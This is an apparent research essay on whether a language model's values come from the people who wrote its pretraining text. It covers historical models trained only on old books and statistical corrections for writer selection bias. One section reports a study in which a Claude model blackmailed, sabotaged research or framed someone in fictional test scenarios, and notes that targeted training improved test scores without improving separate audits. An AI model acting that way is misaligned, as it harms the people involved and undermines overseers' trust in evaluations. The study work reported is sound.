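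The matching documents were usually in the language of the answer, 89% of the time for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. But the models did not reliably share the judgements of people who speak the language. Farid and colleagues compared 13 models with native speakers of six languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.32 in Hindi. Some of that gap may come from the models being worse at Hindi.

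### Moral distinctions in base models

Base models show more directly what pretraining contributes, because they have had no post-training. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. They used moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

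1. They gave each model about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, and about 200 more that only broke a social convention.
2. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each scenario.
3. They subtracted the average activity for the other scenarios from the average for one foundation. The result is a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for that foundation.
4. They ran Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation through the model, and measured how far each post lay along that direction.

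In all seven base models, the directions separated moral posts from the comparison posts for all five foundations. The separation was modest, between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations, even at the layer of each model where it was largest. Still, when the researchers strengthened or weakened a direction while a model answered a moral questionnaire, the model's support for the corresponding foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion in 68 of 70 cases.

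Post-training sharpened these distinctions for care in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and for sanctity in a Mistral model, but blurred them for all five foundations in a Qwen model of similar size. It hardly changed them in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Yu and colleagues show that pretraining on text is enough for a model to learn moral distinctions. But a model that can distinguish betrayal from cruelty may not treat either as worse, so their results provide much less evidence about which values a model will favour, or whether different text would have led to different ones.

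### What reward models keep from their base models

Christian and colleagues did measure which values models favour. They call the Llama reward models' lean towards individual achievement "agency" and the Gemma ones' lean towards relationships "communion", and they measured both in several steps:

1. They took words for agency, such as "success" and "skills", and for communion, such as "love" and "friends", from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and tested.
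2. They wrote 54 versions of a question, half asking for the best thing ever and half for the worst.
3. They had ten reward models score each word as an answer to each question.
4. They ranked the words by score and compared the typical rank of each kind of word between the two families.

When asked for the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The reversal rules out the possibility that the Llama group gives agency words high scores whatever the question.

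The averages were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), a medium-sized effect. Both groups valued communion. When the researchers scored the whole vocabulary that the two families share, the Gemma group's top ten answers included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama group's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Christian and colleagues next looked for the same difference in the language models underneath, using the mathematics of reward training. Training a model on rewards changes its probabilities approximately like this:

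new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly the rewards count. Taking logarithms shows that a word's reward is proportional to log(new probability) − log(old probability), plus a constant. The researchers applied this in reverse. They treated Llama as if someone had made it by training Gemma on rewards, and calculated which words those rewards must have favoured. To keep very rare words from dominating, they weighted each difference by the word's average probability in the two models:

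score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the word's probability in Gemma and q its probability in Llama. If Llama answered "Freedom" 40% of the time and Gemma 10%, the score would be 0.25 × log 4, or about 0.35. A word that Llama used once in a million answers and Gemma once in a hundred million would have a larger log difference but a score of almost zero.

The team compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models on a question about the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size. All of these models had some post-training, but a small Llama and a small Gemma with only pretraining showed the same split between agency and communion words.

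In the last step, the researchers trained reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same settings and the same human comparisons. The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed for the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In other runs, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data left a smaller gap, but closing it took around 100,000 comparisons.

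A reward model built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma one, and even the largest training run did not close its gap with the Llama model. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because the training method preserved more of the original models.

These experiments are good evidence that a reward model's values depend on its base model as well as on the people who supplied the comparisons. They cannot show which text is responsible, because the developers have not disclosed the base models' training data. For Qwen, even the training stage responsible is uncertain, because the researchers started from a version that had already been post-trained.

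### How far later training can move a model

Kutasov and colleagues deliberately tried to change Claude's behaviour, whereas the ordinary comparisons in those experiments were not designed to change a model's balance between freedom and love. They measured how often a Claude model misbehaved in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and found that some training data worked far better than other data. The sizes below are in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

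| Added training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more explanation of its ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on a set 28 times larger, even though in the advice conversations the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. It also improved the model's results on a separate, broader audit more than the larger set did. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

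Training on documents and stories also had lasting effects. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. Because a small amount of text can strongly affect a model's values, correlations like those of Ceron and colleagues are a risky basis for predicting those values.

The new values did not fully replace the old ones. In one test, the original model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had not fully attached itself to the Claude character.

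Developers can now automate some of this work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes how Claude, working autonomously, trained models to score better on benchmarks for ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations, without reducing the models' capabilities. But better benchmark scores can be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like their test improved results on that test but not on separate audits.

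In December, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, gave a similar warning in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Studies that follow values through post-training are consistent with this account. Liu, Xu and colleagues substantially changed a model's preferences on the questions their training covered. Christian and colleagues cite work by Murthy and colleagues (2026), who tracked how models trade one value against another during training on human feedback. Models with different bases started furthest apart and grew more similar, but never fully converged.

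Post-training therefore seems able to override pretraining on the matters developers choose to work on, while leaving much of its influence in place elsewhere. Developers give a great deal of attention to blackmail but probably very little to whether families should look after elderly relatives at home, so a model's answer to the latter question may depend mostly on whatever people happened to write.

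### Changing only the text

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran controlled experiments of this kind with a small model that learns from about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Pretraining it takes about 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. They measured bias by how often the model assigned a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to one that contradicted the stereotype.

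In one experiment, researchers copied every sentence that mentioned gender, swapped the genders in the copies, and added them to the training corpus. This made the corpus 59% larger and clearly reduced the model's bias. Duplicating the same number of random sentences had only a small effect, so the balance of the text mattered more than its length.

In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues deleted every toxic or hateful sentence, about 3% of the corpus. Bias fell significantly, and it fell much less when they deleted the same number of harmless sentences. They also had a language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, but this helped surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting model may have introduced its biases.

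This is causal evidence that pretraining text affects a model's associations. But the model is too small to discuss its values, and a stereotype is a belief about a group rather than a view of what matters. The researchers also changed the text's content but not who wrote it, since a man's novel with "he" and "she" swapped is still a novel by a man.

Of the links from text to values, the best established is that changing a model's text can change its stereotypes and its conduct. Moral distinctions appear during pretraining, and some differences in values between base models survive later training. None of these studies shows that a model takes on the values of the people who wrote more of its text. Testing that would require an experiment along these lines:

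1. Collect text with a record of each author's schooling, or some other trait that surveys also measure.
2. Build five corpora of equal size, in which people without a degree wrote 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the text. Match them for date and genre.
3. Pretrain the same model from scratch on each corpus, several times over, because two runs on identical text can also differ.
4. Ask every model survey questions on which people with and without degrees disagree.
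5. Give all the models the same post-training and ask again.

If the models' answers changed in proportion to the authors' shares of the text, pretraining would be reproducing the text's skew. If they changed more than proportionally, pretraining would be amplifying it. If the answers differed before post-training but not after, developers would have less reason to worry about who wrote the pretraining text, at least on those questions.

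People with and without degrees may write about different things, which would complicate the design. Matching the corpora by topic would remove that part of the difference between them, but without matching, the researchers couldn't tell whether the writers' opinions or their subjects had changed the model. They would need to run the experiment both with and without matching.

It would also be expensive, because a model that can answer survey questions needs far more text than the one Trhlik and colleagues used. Few web pages identify their author, let alone the author's education, but dates are much easier to find. Training a model only on books from before a certain year excludes later authors, though it also changes the subjects and the language.

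## Models trained only on old texts

Several groups have already trained models only on text from before a certain year. Most of them want to study history, but their models also help with the question of whose outlook a model acquires, because the corpus is closed and the developers know what is in it. A current model has read the writers of 1900 along with a century of historians and novelists writing about 1900, and its answers may come from any of them. A model whose text stops in 1913 can learn about farm labourers only from people who wrote at the time, when little more than a fifth of the world's adults could read. (Whether the values of people long dead should count is a separate matter.)

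### Stand-ins for past populations

In 2024 the psychologist Michael Varnum and three colleagues proposed using such models as research participants. Psychologists could give a questionnaire to a model trained on the writing of people who are now dead. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes their hope that answers from these "faux individuals" can "reflect the psychology of past societies". Varnum told Scientific American about a study in which simulated participants from ChatGPT reproduced the results of 70 large survey experiments with a correlation of about 0.9. He reasoned that if models built from modern writing can do this for modern people, models built from ancient writing might do it for ancient people.

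The analogy between ChatGPT and models trained only on old texts has two weaknesses. Survey experiments usually measure how much a change of wording or message shifts people's answers, and a model could predict those shifts while being wrong about how many people held a view. Researchers could also check ChatGPT's answers against living respondents, but they can't survey the people who lived when the old texts were written.

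In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, Thierry Poibeau (2026) argues that models trained only on old texts represent the structure of surviving archives, which literacy, genre and preservation have all biased, and do not simulate past minds or populations. Poibeau separates textual, discursive and population-level claims. One might claim, for example, that old books often praise obedient children (textual), that praising obedience was the accepted way to write about children (discursive), or that most parents wanted obedient children (population-level). A model of the books could support the first claim and perhaps the second. The third also depends on how parents who wrote differed from parents who didn't.

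Some of the people building these models accept much of the concern about selection bias. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth (2025) hope to extend measurements of attitudes further into the past. Their paper, *History LLMs*, also reports a warning from another researcher, Ahmad, that such models condense archives and may reproduce the colonial hierarchies that shaped those archives.

### How developers build them

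In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) that they trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913.

| Source | Share of TypewriterLM's text |
|---|---|
| Books from Harvard's libraries | 97.68% |
| Books from the British Library | 1.69% |
| Debates in the British Parliament | 0.36% |
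| Royal Society scientific papers | 0.13% |
| Trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court | 0.07% |
| Other collections | About 0.06% |

The trials contain something close to the speech of ordinary Londoners, but they supply only about one token in 1,400. The Harvard books lean towards American publications. The model's picture of the world before 1914 therefore comes largely from books that an American university chose to collect.

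Talkie is bigger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of English training text from before 1931. Its text includes newspapers, patents and case law as well as books (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Göttlich's team in Zurich has built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Luo and colleagues report that it was trained on 80 billion tokens.

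Talkie's cutoff comes from American copyright law, which now leaves works published up to the end of 1930 free to use. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chronologic* that publishing practices and copyright make usable text most plentiful in the century before 1931, especially in English. Levine and colleagues also kept mostly to English because it is their native language and they needed to be able to check the documents. They want to add other languages, partly to widen the range of perspectives.

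Developers need example questions and answers to train a base model to converse, but modern examples would introduce modern values. Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and similar books. But they then used one Claude model to judge Talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. An earlier version wrote listicles after this process, and they acknowledge that the feedback made Talkie's behaviour less true to the period.

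Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule. Every answer in their examples could use only words from an old source passage, plus common function words such as "the". This keeps out modern vocabulary, but modern models still helped choose the examples, so the selection could reflect modern preferences about answers.

### Later text that slips in

Researchers call it leakage when text from after the cutoff gets into the corpus. This can happen when a library has the wrong date for a book or a modern editor has added footnotes to an old one. Talkie's answers show some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM could describe the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that answer to the Harvard data, which sometimes lists a journal under the year it began, so later volumes of journals founded before 1913 passed the filter.

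They also questioned the models about 1,744 historical events, counting an answer as correct if it added correct information. One chat version of TypewriterLM answered correctly for 0.6% of events after its cutoff, and Talkie for 0.9%. These low figures partly reflect poor recall, since the same versions answered correctly for only 20.3% and 53.3% of earlier events.

Luo and colleagues point out that leaked values are much harder to find than leaked facts. A mention of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 reveals a leak, but opposition to segregation may not, because some people opposed it long before 1913. A model's tolerant answer might come from the writing of a tolerant Victorian or from a later journal with the wrong date.

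### Whose outlook Talkie acquired

Before Talkie's release, the historian Benjamin Breen asked 70 copies of the model for their profession, age and place of residence (*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, 2026). The people they described were overwhelmingly male, often lived in London, and tended to have occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. These are roughly the people who published in English in the nineteenth century.

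Breen also asked 100 copies what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. That is oddly early for a model whose corpus runs to 1930 and probably has more text from its later decades. Breen suspects that the etiquette manuals used in post-training shifted the chat version towards the Victorian era. So Talkie's self-descriptions reflect its post-training as well as its corpus, and the same manuals may partly explain the London gentlemen.

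*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918, offers evidence that bears more directly on values. When researchers gave a small model the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", it continued with a newspaper column about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of the period's antisemitism. A larger model continued a neutral news opening with a birth notice. These are single samples, and the first prompt made the subject likely. Still, the small model learned this hostile portrayal from its training text, and it could have learned Jewish tavern-keepers' own views only if someone had printed those too.

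### Asking a modern model to imitate the past

Researchers would save a great deal of money if a current model could answer as someone from 1913. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. A program trained to date prose most often placed its continuations in the twenty-first century.

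The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 means no difference, to compare the estimated dates of real and imitated passages. GPT-4o scored 0.310 when given one example and 0.350 when given 20. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006. A smaller version of GPT-4o scored 0.002 after fine-tuning, a short course of further training, on about two thousand old passages.

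Expert readers were harder to fool. The team chose subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus. The experts tried to pick out a genuine passage from among three imitations. They chose the genuine passage 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. If they had been unable to tell those two apart, they would have chosen each about 43% of the time.

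In an earlier version of the experiment, experts judged whether single answers were plausible for 1914. They found the task difficult and agreed only moderately with one another. One question they struggled with was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Anyone grading how well a model reflects past values faces the same problem.

Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation may require pretraining on period text. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026), Fittschen and colleagues likewise found that models trained from scratch stayed within period boundaries better than fine-tuned models.

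### Chronologic

Chronologic is a larger test, with 866 questions from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930. Its makers started with a random selection from the Harvard collection and removed well-known authors, whom commercial models might have memorised. To include perspectives that the selection had missed, they then added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from Bombay, Dublin, Madras, Peking and Tokyo.

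Each question specifies a context. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, according to Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the lead. One of the wrong options, which gives Macaulay the credit, comes from an 1882 report by the colonial government. Both passages are authentic, so a model has to choose between them by who would have written each one.

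There are two ways to score a model. In the first, researchers compare the probability it gives to the genuine answer with the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. In the second, the model writes its own answer. For 520 of the questions, a Claude model compares this with the genuine answer, and the model passes if its answer is at least as good. The other 346 require finer judgement:

1. The team collected one or more genuine answers to each question and several weaker ones.
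2. A newer Claude model compared every pair, in both orders, and chose the answer that fitted the context better.
3. The team gave each answer a strength, using the Bradley–Terry formula, which resembles a chess rating. If two answers have strengths a and b, the first wins with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b), so a lead of 1 means winning about 73% of the time.
4. They found the strength of a tested model's answer by comparing it with the same set.
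5. They converted its distance from the genuine answers into a score, set so that an average genuine answer receives 90 out of 100.

Talkie's base model scored highest when models were judged by the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. This test left out the commercial models, because their developers don't usually reveal those probabilities. The fairest comparison is with a model that Levine and colleagues trained on modern web pages, using the same design and computing budget. Talkie picked the genuine answer for 39.5% of the questions about missing text, and the modern model for 18.2%. On questions that called for a passage from a particular perspective, the figures were 24.9% and 13.6%. This controlled comparison shows that changing the training text changes the probabilities a model assigns. But much of the difference may be style, because the modern model can assign a higher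 probability to modern phrasing whatever opinion it expresses.

Free answers reversed the order.

| Model | Missing text | Writing from a given perspective | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

General ability explains only part of the commercial models' lead on perspective. GPT-5.4's score for writing from a perspective fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when it received the right questions with the wrong contexts. The best models still tended towards caricature, for instance by making nineteenth-century women overly pious.

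Underwood and colleagues argue that the two scores measure different abilities. A good free answer shows that a model can produce at least one suitable response. Good probabilities would show that the model reflects how likely a period's writers were to say various things. Estimating how common a value was among writers requires this second ability, and none of the models tested was accurate enough for that.

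Even a perfect score would not show what everyone else thought. The formerly enslaved man's autobiography tests whether a model can adopt his perspective when asked, but doesn't show how many people shared it. In *Success Without Measure*, Devereaux (2026) criticises this kind of validation more generally, because the methods that make texts measurable also determine the evidence used to judge success. In this case, the Harvard collection supplied both most of TypewriterLM's training text and the starting sample for Chronologic. Underwood and colleagues accept that published writing mostly reflects elite experience, and say that a test based on random people from the streets of 1850 would be "very difficult indeed to construct".

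### Testing for people who did not write

Early opinion polls are one possible check, because pollsters questioned people who would never have published anything. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) adapted 12 old survey questions for Talkie in *Time Machine Experiments*. In one, from 1936, pollsters asked people whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. A researcher could have Talkie answer the question hundreds of times and compare the proportion of each answer with the poll's results.

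In the main experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 240 people talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted its moral judgements. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people a century ago valued being kind and honest. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. Participants evidently took Talkie as evidence about the people of 1930. Yakura and colleagues warn against this, and describe Talkie as an extension of what people wrote and preserved.

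The poll comparison is also imperfect because the 1936 question came six years after Talkie's cutoff, with much of the Great Depression in between, and early American polls underrepresented women and Black people. A Ranke-4B model with a 1946 cutoff would close the time gap, but its developers would first have to remove newspaper reports of poll results from the training text. *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion* (2023) adapted modern models to particular news sources and compared their predictions with polls. A historical version could show whose answers a model trained on one newspaper predicts well or poorly.

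For earlier periods, court testimony is probably the best candidate. TypewriterLM was trained on the Old Bailey trials, so a fair test would need a version trained without them. Researchers could then check whether that version gave higher probability to a witness's statement than to an invented one in the same style that expressed a different attitude. Where a court recorded who signed with a name and who made a mark, they could compare the model's accuracy for the two groups. Lower accuracy for those who made a mark would suggest that the model had learned less about them from the books, although the clerk's wording would affect the results for both groups.

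Breen proposed two ideas for new models, post-training one on the Old Bailey trials and building imaginary citizens from parish and court records, but had not carried out either. The evaluations by Luo's and Levine's teams cover knowledge, language and reasoning, and Chronologic covers how well models fit published texts. None of these evaluations compares a model's values with those of people who did not write.

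A current commercial model might do better on such a test than a period model, because its training data also includes the work of social historians who studied the court records. Göttlich and colleagues regard later knowledge as contamination, and they are right if the goal is to reconstruct what people expected in 1913. But some of that knowledge may be worth keeping if the goal is to estimate what a farm labourer valued.

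## How a preference learner could correct for selection

Social historians who study farm labourers account for who could write, look for other kinds of evidence, and admit when the evidence runs out. A preference learner could use statistical versions of these methods. Each method needs different information and corrects a different problem.

| Remedy | What it needs | Known traits affect who writes | The value itself affects who writes | Some groups never write | Misleading testimony |
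|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight the texts | Authors' traits and population counts | Repairs | No | No | No |
| Model who writes | How much more often one side writes | Repairs | Repairs, if the rates are right | No | No |
| Check against a random sample | Answers from the whole population | Repairs | Repairs, if people respond | Repairs, if the sample reaches them | Only if the answers are honest |
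| Collect new testimony | Living people who are willing to talk | Helps | Only if collectors choose people at random | Helps | Can add more |
| Ask the person affected | Someone to ask | Yes, for that person | Yes, for that person | Yes, for that person | Only if the answer is honest |

### Reweighting the texts

Suppose group A is 40% of a population but writes 80% of the texts, and group B is everyone else. In the texts, 70% of A's writers and 30% of B's support some practice. Counting texts gives 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%, or 62% support.

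Post-stratification gives each group its share of the population instead of its share of the texts:

estimate = sum over groups of (share of population × support among the group's writers)

This gives 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30%, or 46%.

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same figure by counting each writer as 1/π people, where π is the probability that someone like them writes. If 80 of the 400 people in A write and 20 of the 600 in B do, each writer in A counts as 5 people and each writer in B as 30. The 56 supporters who write in A then count as 280 people and the 6 in B as 180, for a total of 460 supporters out of 1,000. The uneven weights make the estimate noisier, so an estimate from these 100 texts is only about as precise as one from 50 equally weighted texts.

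Both methods assume that writers and non-writers in the same group hold the same views. If B's non-writers support the practice less than its writers do, so that only 20% of B as a whole supports it, the true figure is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%, or 40%. Reweighting then removes 16 of the 22 points of error, and the texts contain no sign of the remaining six.

The best-known success of reweighting is a poll of people who played games on Microsoft's Xbox. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) reports answers collected from 345,858 players in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of players but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65% of players but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost.

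The team corrected the answers in three steps:

1. They divided voters into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote.
2. They estimated support for Barack Obama in each cell with a multilevel regression, which fills in cells with few or no players by borrowing from similar cells.
3. They weighted each cell by its share of the electorate, which they took from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008.

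On the day before the election, the corrected estimate was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. The method worked even for women aged 65 and over, who are unlikely to use an Xbox. The estimate of Obama's support among them was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

But Wang and colleagues knew each player's party and previous vote, which strongly predict the current vote. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) found that support for the candidates in the same data seemed to swing during the campaign, even after demographic weighting. When they also adjusted for party, they found that much of the movement came from Democrats and Republicans answering at different rates. A historian may know a letter-writer's sex and county, but seldom has anything as informative as a previous vote.

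Web text is even harder to correct, because most pages don't record who wrote them. A developer could train a classifier to predict the author's group from the text, but its mistakes would undo much of the correction. Suppose it is right 80% of the time for both groups in the example. It then labels 16 of the 80 texts from A as B, and 16 of the 20 texts from B correctly, so half of the texts labelled B come from A. Reweighting by these labels gives 57%, which removes less than a third of the gap between 62% and 46%. A classifier that used opinions as clues to the author's group would introduce further errors.

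Developers could more easily reweight the judgements people give in post-training because they can ask those people about themselves, though developers rarely publish the answers.

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a simple correction on models that detect offensive tweets. They simulated a population split equally between two groups, one quicker to find tweets offensive than the other. They then took a pool of raters in which the more easily offended group made up only a third, and duplicated that group's labels to restore the balance. A model trained on the corrected data predicted how many people would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced pool. For hate speech, which was rarer, the correction did not clearly help. The usual score for yes-or-no accuracy barely differed between the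 models, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the effect of the imbalance.

The test also favoured reweighting. The simulation gave missing raters the same tendencies as present raters of the same kind, so the method's main assumption was true by design.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used real people's preferences. Their data came from PRISM, a 2024 dataset that records how people rated chatbots' answers along with details about the people. They trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model in several ways, including these:

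- **Everyone.** One copy learned from all 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 people.
- **Weights.** Another used the same comparisons, but weighted each person by their chance of selection for a panel matching the US adult population on seven traits.
- **One panel.** A third learned only from a single panel of 145 people, who supplied 5,737 comparisons.

GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write. The weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time, while the panel model beat it 62% of the time.

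Sana and colleagues conclude that it is better to start with a representative group of raters than to correct the data afterwards. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they drew the panel from the same pool of raters after PRISM had collected the data. They also prove that the weighted training objective equals the panel objective averaged over all possible panels, so better demographic balance cannot explain why the panel did so much better than the weights. They may have drawn a lucky panel. Training repeatedly on a small dataset may also have affected the results, although the methods ranked the same when they shortened the training. The panel matched the United States in age and religion but not in nationality, since only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's American group.

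Demographic traits may also be the wrong traits to weight by. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred raters' values from examples of their judgements, then grouped the raters by those values. These groups predicted judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups. No census counts people by such groups, so a developer would not know how much weight each should get.

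None of these experiments reweighted pretraining text. Some of a base model's values persist through post-training, so even perfectly weighted raters could leave much of the original skew in place.

### Modelling who writes

If holding a value affects whether people write about it, the learner has to estimate both how common the value is and how often each side writes, and the texts alone cannot determine both. In the example, 6 of the 600 people in B wrote in favour of the practice and 14 wrote against it. These counts fit 30% support if 3.3% of each side writes, but they fit 20% support equally well if 5% of supporters and 2.9% of opponents write.

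The economist James Heckman published the best-known solution in 1979. Heckman's correction uses something that changes how many people write without changing what they value. If the hidden reasons for writing follow a bell curve, then:

writers' average = population average + c × λ

The term c measures how strongly the hidden reasons for writing are associated with the value. λ depends only on the share of people who write. It is about 2.67 when 1% write and 0.80 when half do, and it approaches zero as the share approaches 100%.

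For example, two towns might be equally pious, but only one has a post office. In that town, half of the people write letters, and the writers average 5.40 on a piety scale. In the other town, 1% write, and they average 6.33. The averages differ by 0.93 and the values of λ by 1.87, so c is about 0.93 / 1.87, or 0.5. Subtracting c times the first town's λ (0.5 × 0.80) from 5.40 gives a population average of 5.0. In effect, the method uses how the writers' average falls as more people write to estimate what it would be if everyone wrote.

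This correction works only if the post office affects whether people write letters but not how pious they are. A new school would be a poor substitute because schools teach values as well as writing. The comparison could also mislead if the post office opened in the richer town, where people were already less pious. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the curve, especially when few people write and the curve has to be extended far beyond the data.

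A Bayesian learner can correct for selection without measured writing rates if it has a reasonable prior for them. Suppose its prior is that supporters in B were between one and three times as likely to write as opponents. Dividing the odds of support in B's texts by that ratio puts B's support between 12.5% and 30%. The estimate for the whole population is then between 35.5% and 46%, which includes the true 40%.

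Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested this approach on ratings of a language model's answers. They started with answers that GPT-4 had scored, 62.5% of which counted as good. They then simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to click thumbs-down on a bad answer as thumbs-up on a good one, and tried to recover the 62.5% figure from the clicks.

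| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the clicks | 26% |
| Weighting by topic | 38% |
| Bayesian model with vague priors for click rates, varying by topic | 30% |
| Same model with informed priors for click rates | 55% |

The informed priors assumed that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click. The model used no prior information about how good the answers were. Its 95% interval was wide, from 38% to 72%, but contained the true value. Across simulations with different amounts of selection, its error was between 4 and 13 points.

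The test favored the informed model, because the simulation drew satisfied users' click rates from a range of 2% to 12%, whose midpoint is exactly 7%. When the researchers removed the link between satisfaction and clicking, the prior made the estimate worse, because a learner that assumes a silent majority will infer one even if it doesn't exist. The informed model was off by 12.5 points and the plain average by only 2.5.

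Chatbot developers at least know how many users didn't click. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a 2026 paper, considers signals such as whether a user copies an answer. It warns that a user who copies nothing may still have liked the answer, and that some answers are more likely to draw a response than others. A reward model trained to treat not copying as disapproval would therefore learn partly which answers users tend to copy, not just which ones they like.

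For written text, estimates of the writing rates could come from several places:

- **Surveys that ask about posting.** Researchers can ask a random sample of people what they think and whether they have written about it. This gives both rates directly, but only for living people and for the subjects in the survey.
- **Votes.** A town's referendum on a new old people's home gives a true count to compare with the letters in its newspaper.
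- **Compulsory writing.** If every pupil in a school has to write an essay on a subject, researchers can compare those essays with what the same pupils post by choice. The pupils may write what their teacher wants to read, though.

Morandi and Viswanathan expect their click rates to carry over to new versions of a product as long as the buttons stay the same. The rates at which people write about their views are unlikely to be as stable from one subject to another. For example, supporters may write more than opponents about a referendum on a home for the elderly, but less than opponents about a referendum on abortion. A learner that takes its prior for writing rates from one subject should therefore make it much wider before applying it to another.

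### Checking against a random sample

A small random sample can correct a large biased source of predictions without anyone knowing why the predictions are biased. Prediction-powered inference does this with the formula:

estimate = average prediction for the population + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample

Suppose a model trained on the texts in the example predicts that 62% of the population supports the practice. Researchers then ask a random sample of 200 people, and 41% say they support it, while the model predicts 63% for the same people. The correction is 41 − 63, or −22 points, which lowers the population estimate from 62% to 40%. This calculation is the same whether the error came from group A's larger output, group B's silent opponents or the model's own faults.

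The predictions can also make the estimate more precise than the sample would be alone. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give an approximate rule:

effective sample size = n / (1 − R²)

Here n is the number of people in the sample and R² is the share of the variation in their answers that the model predicts. If R² is 0.1, a sample of 1,000 is equivalent to one of about 1,110.

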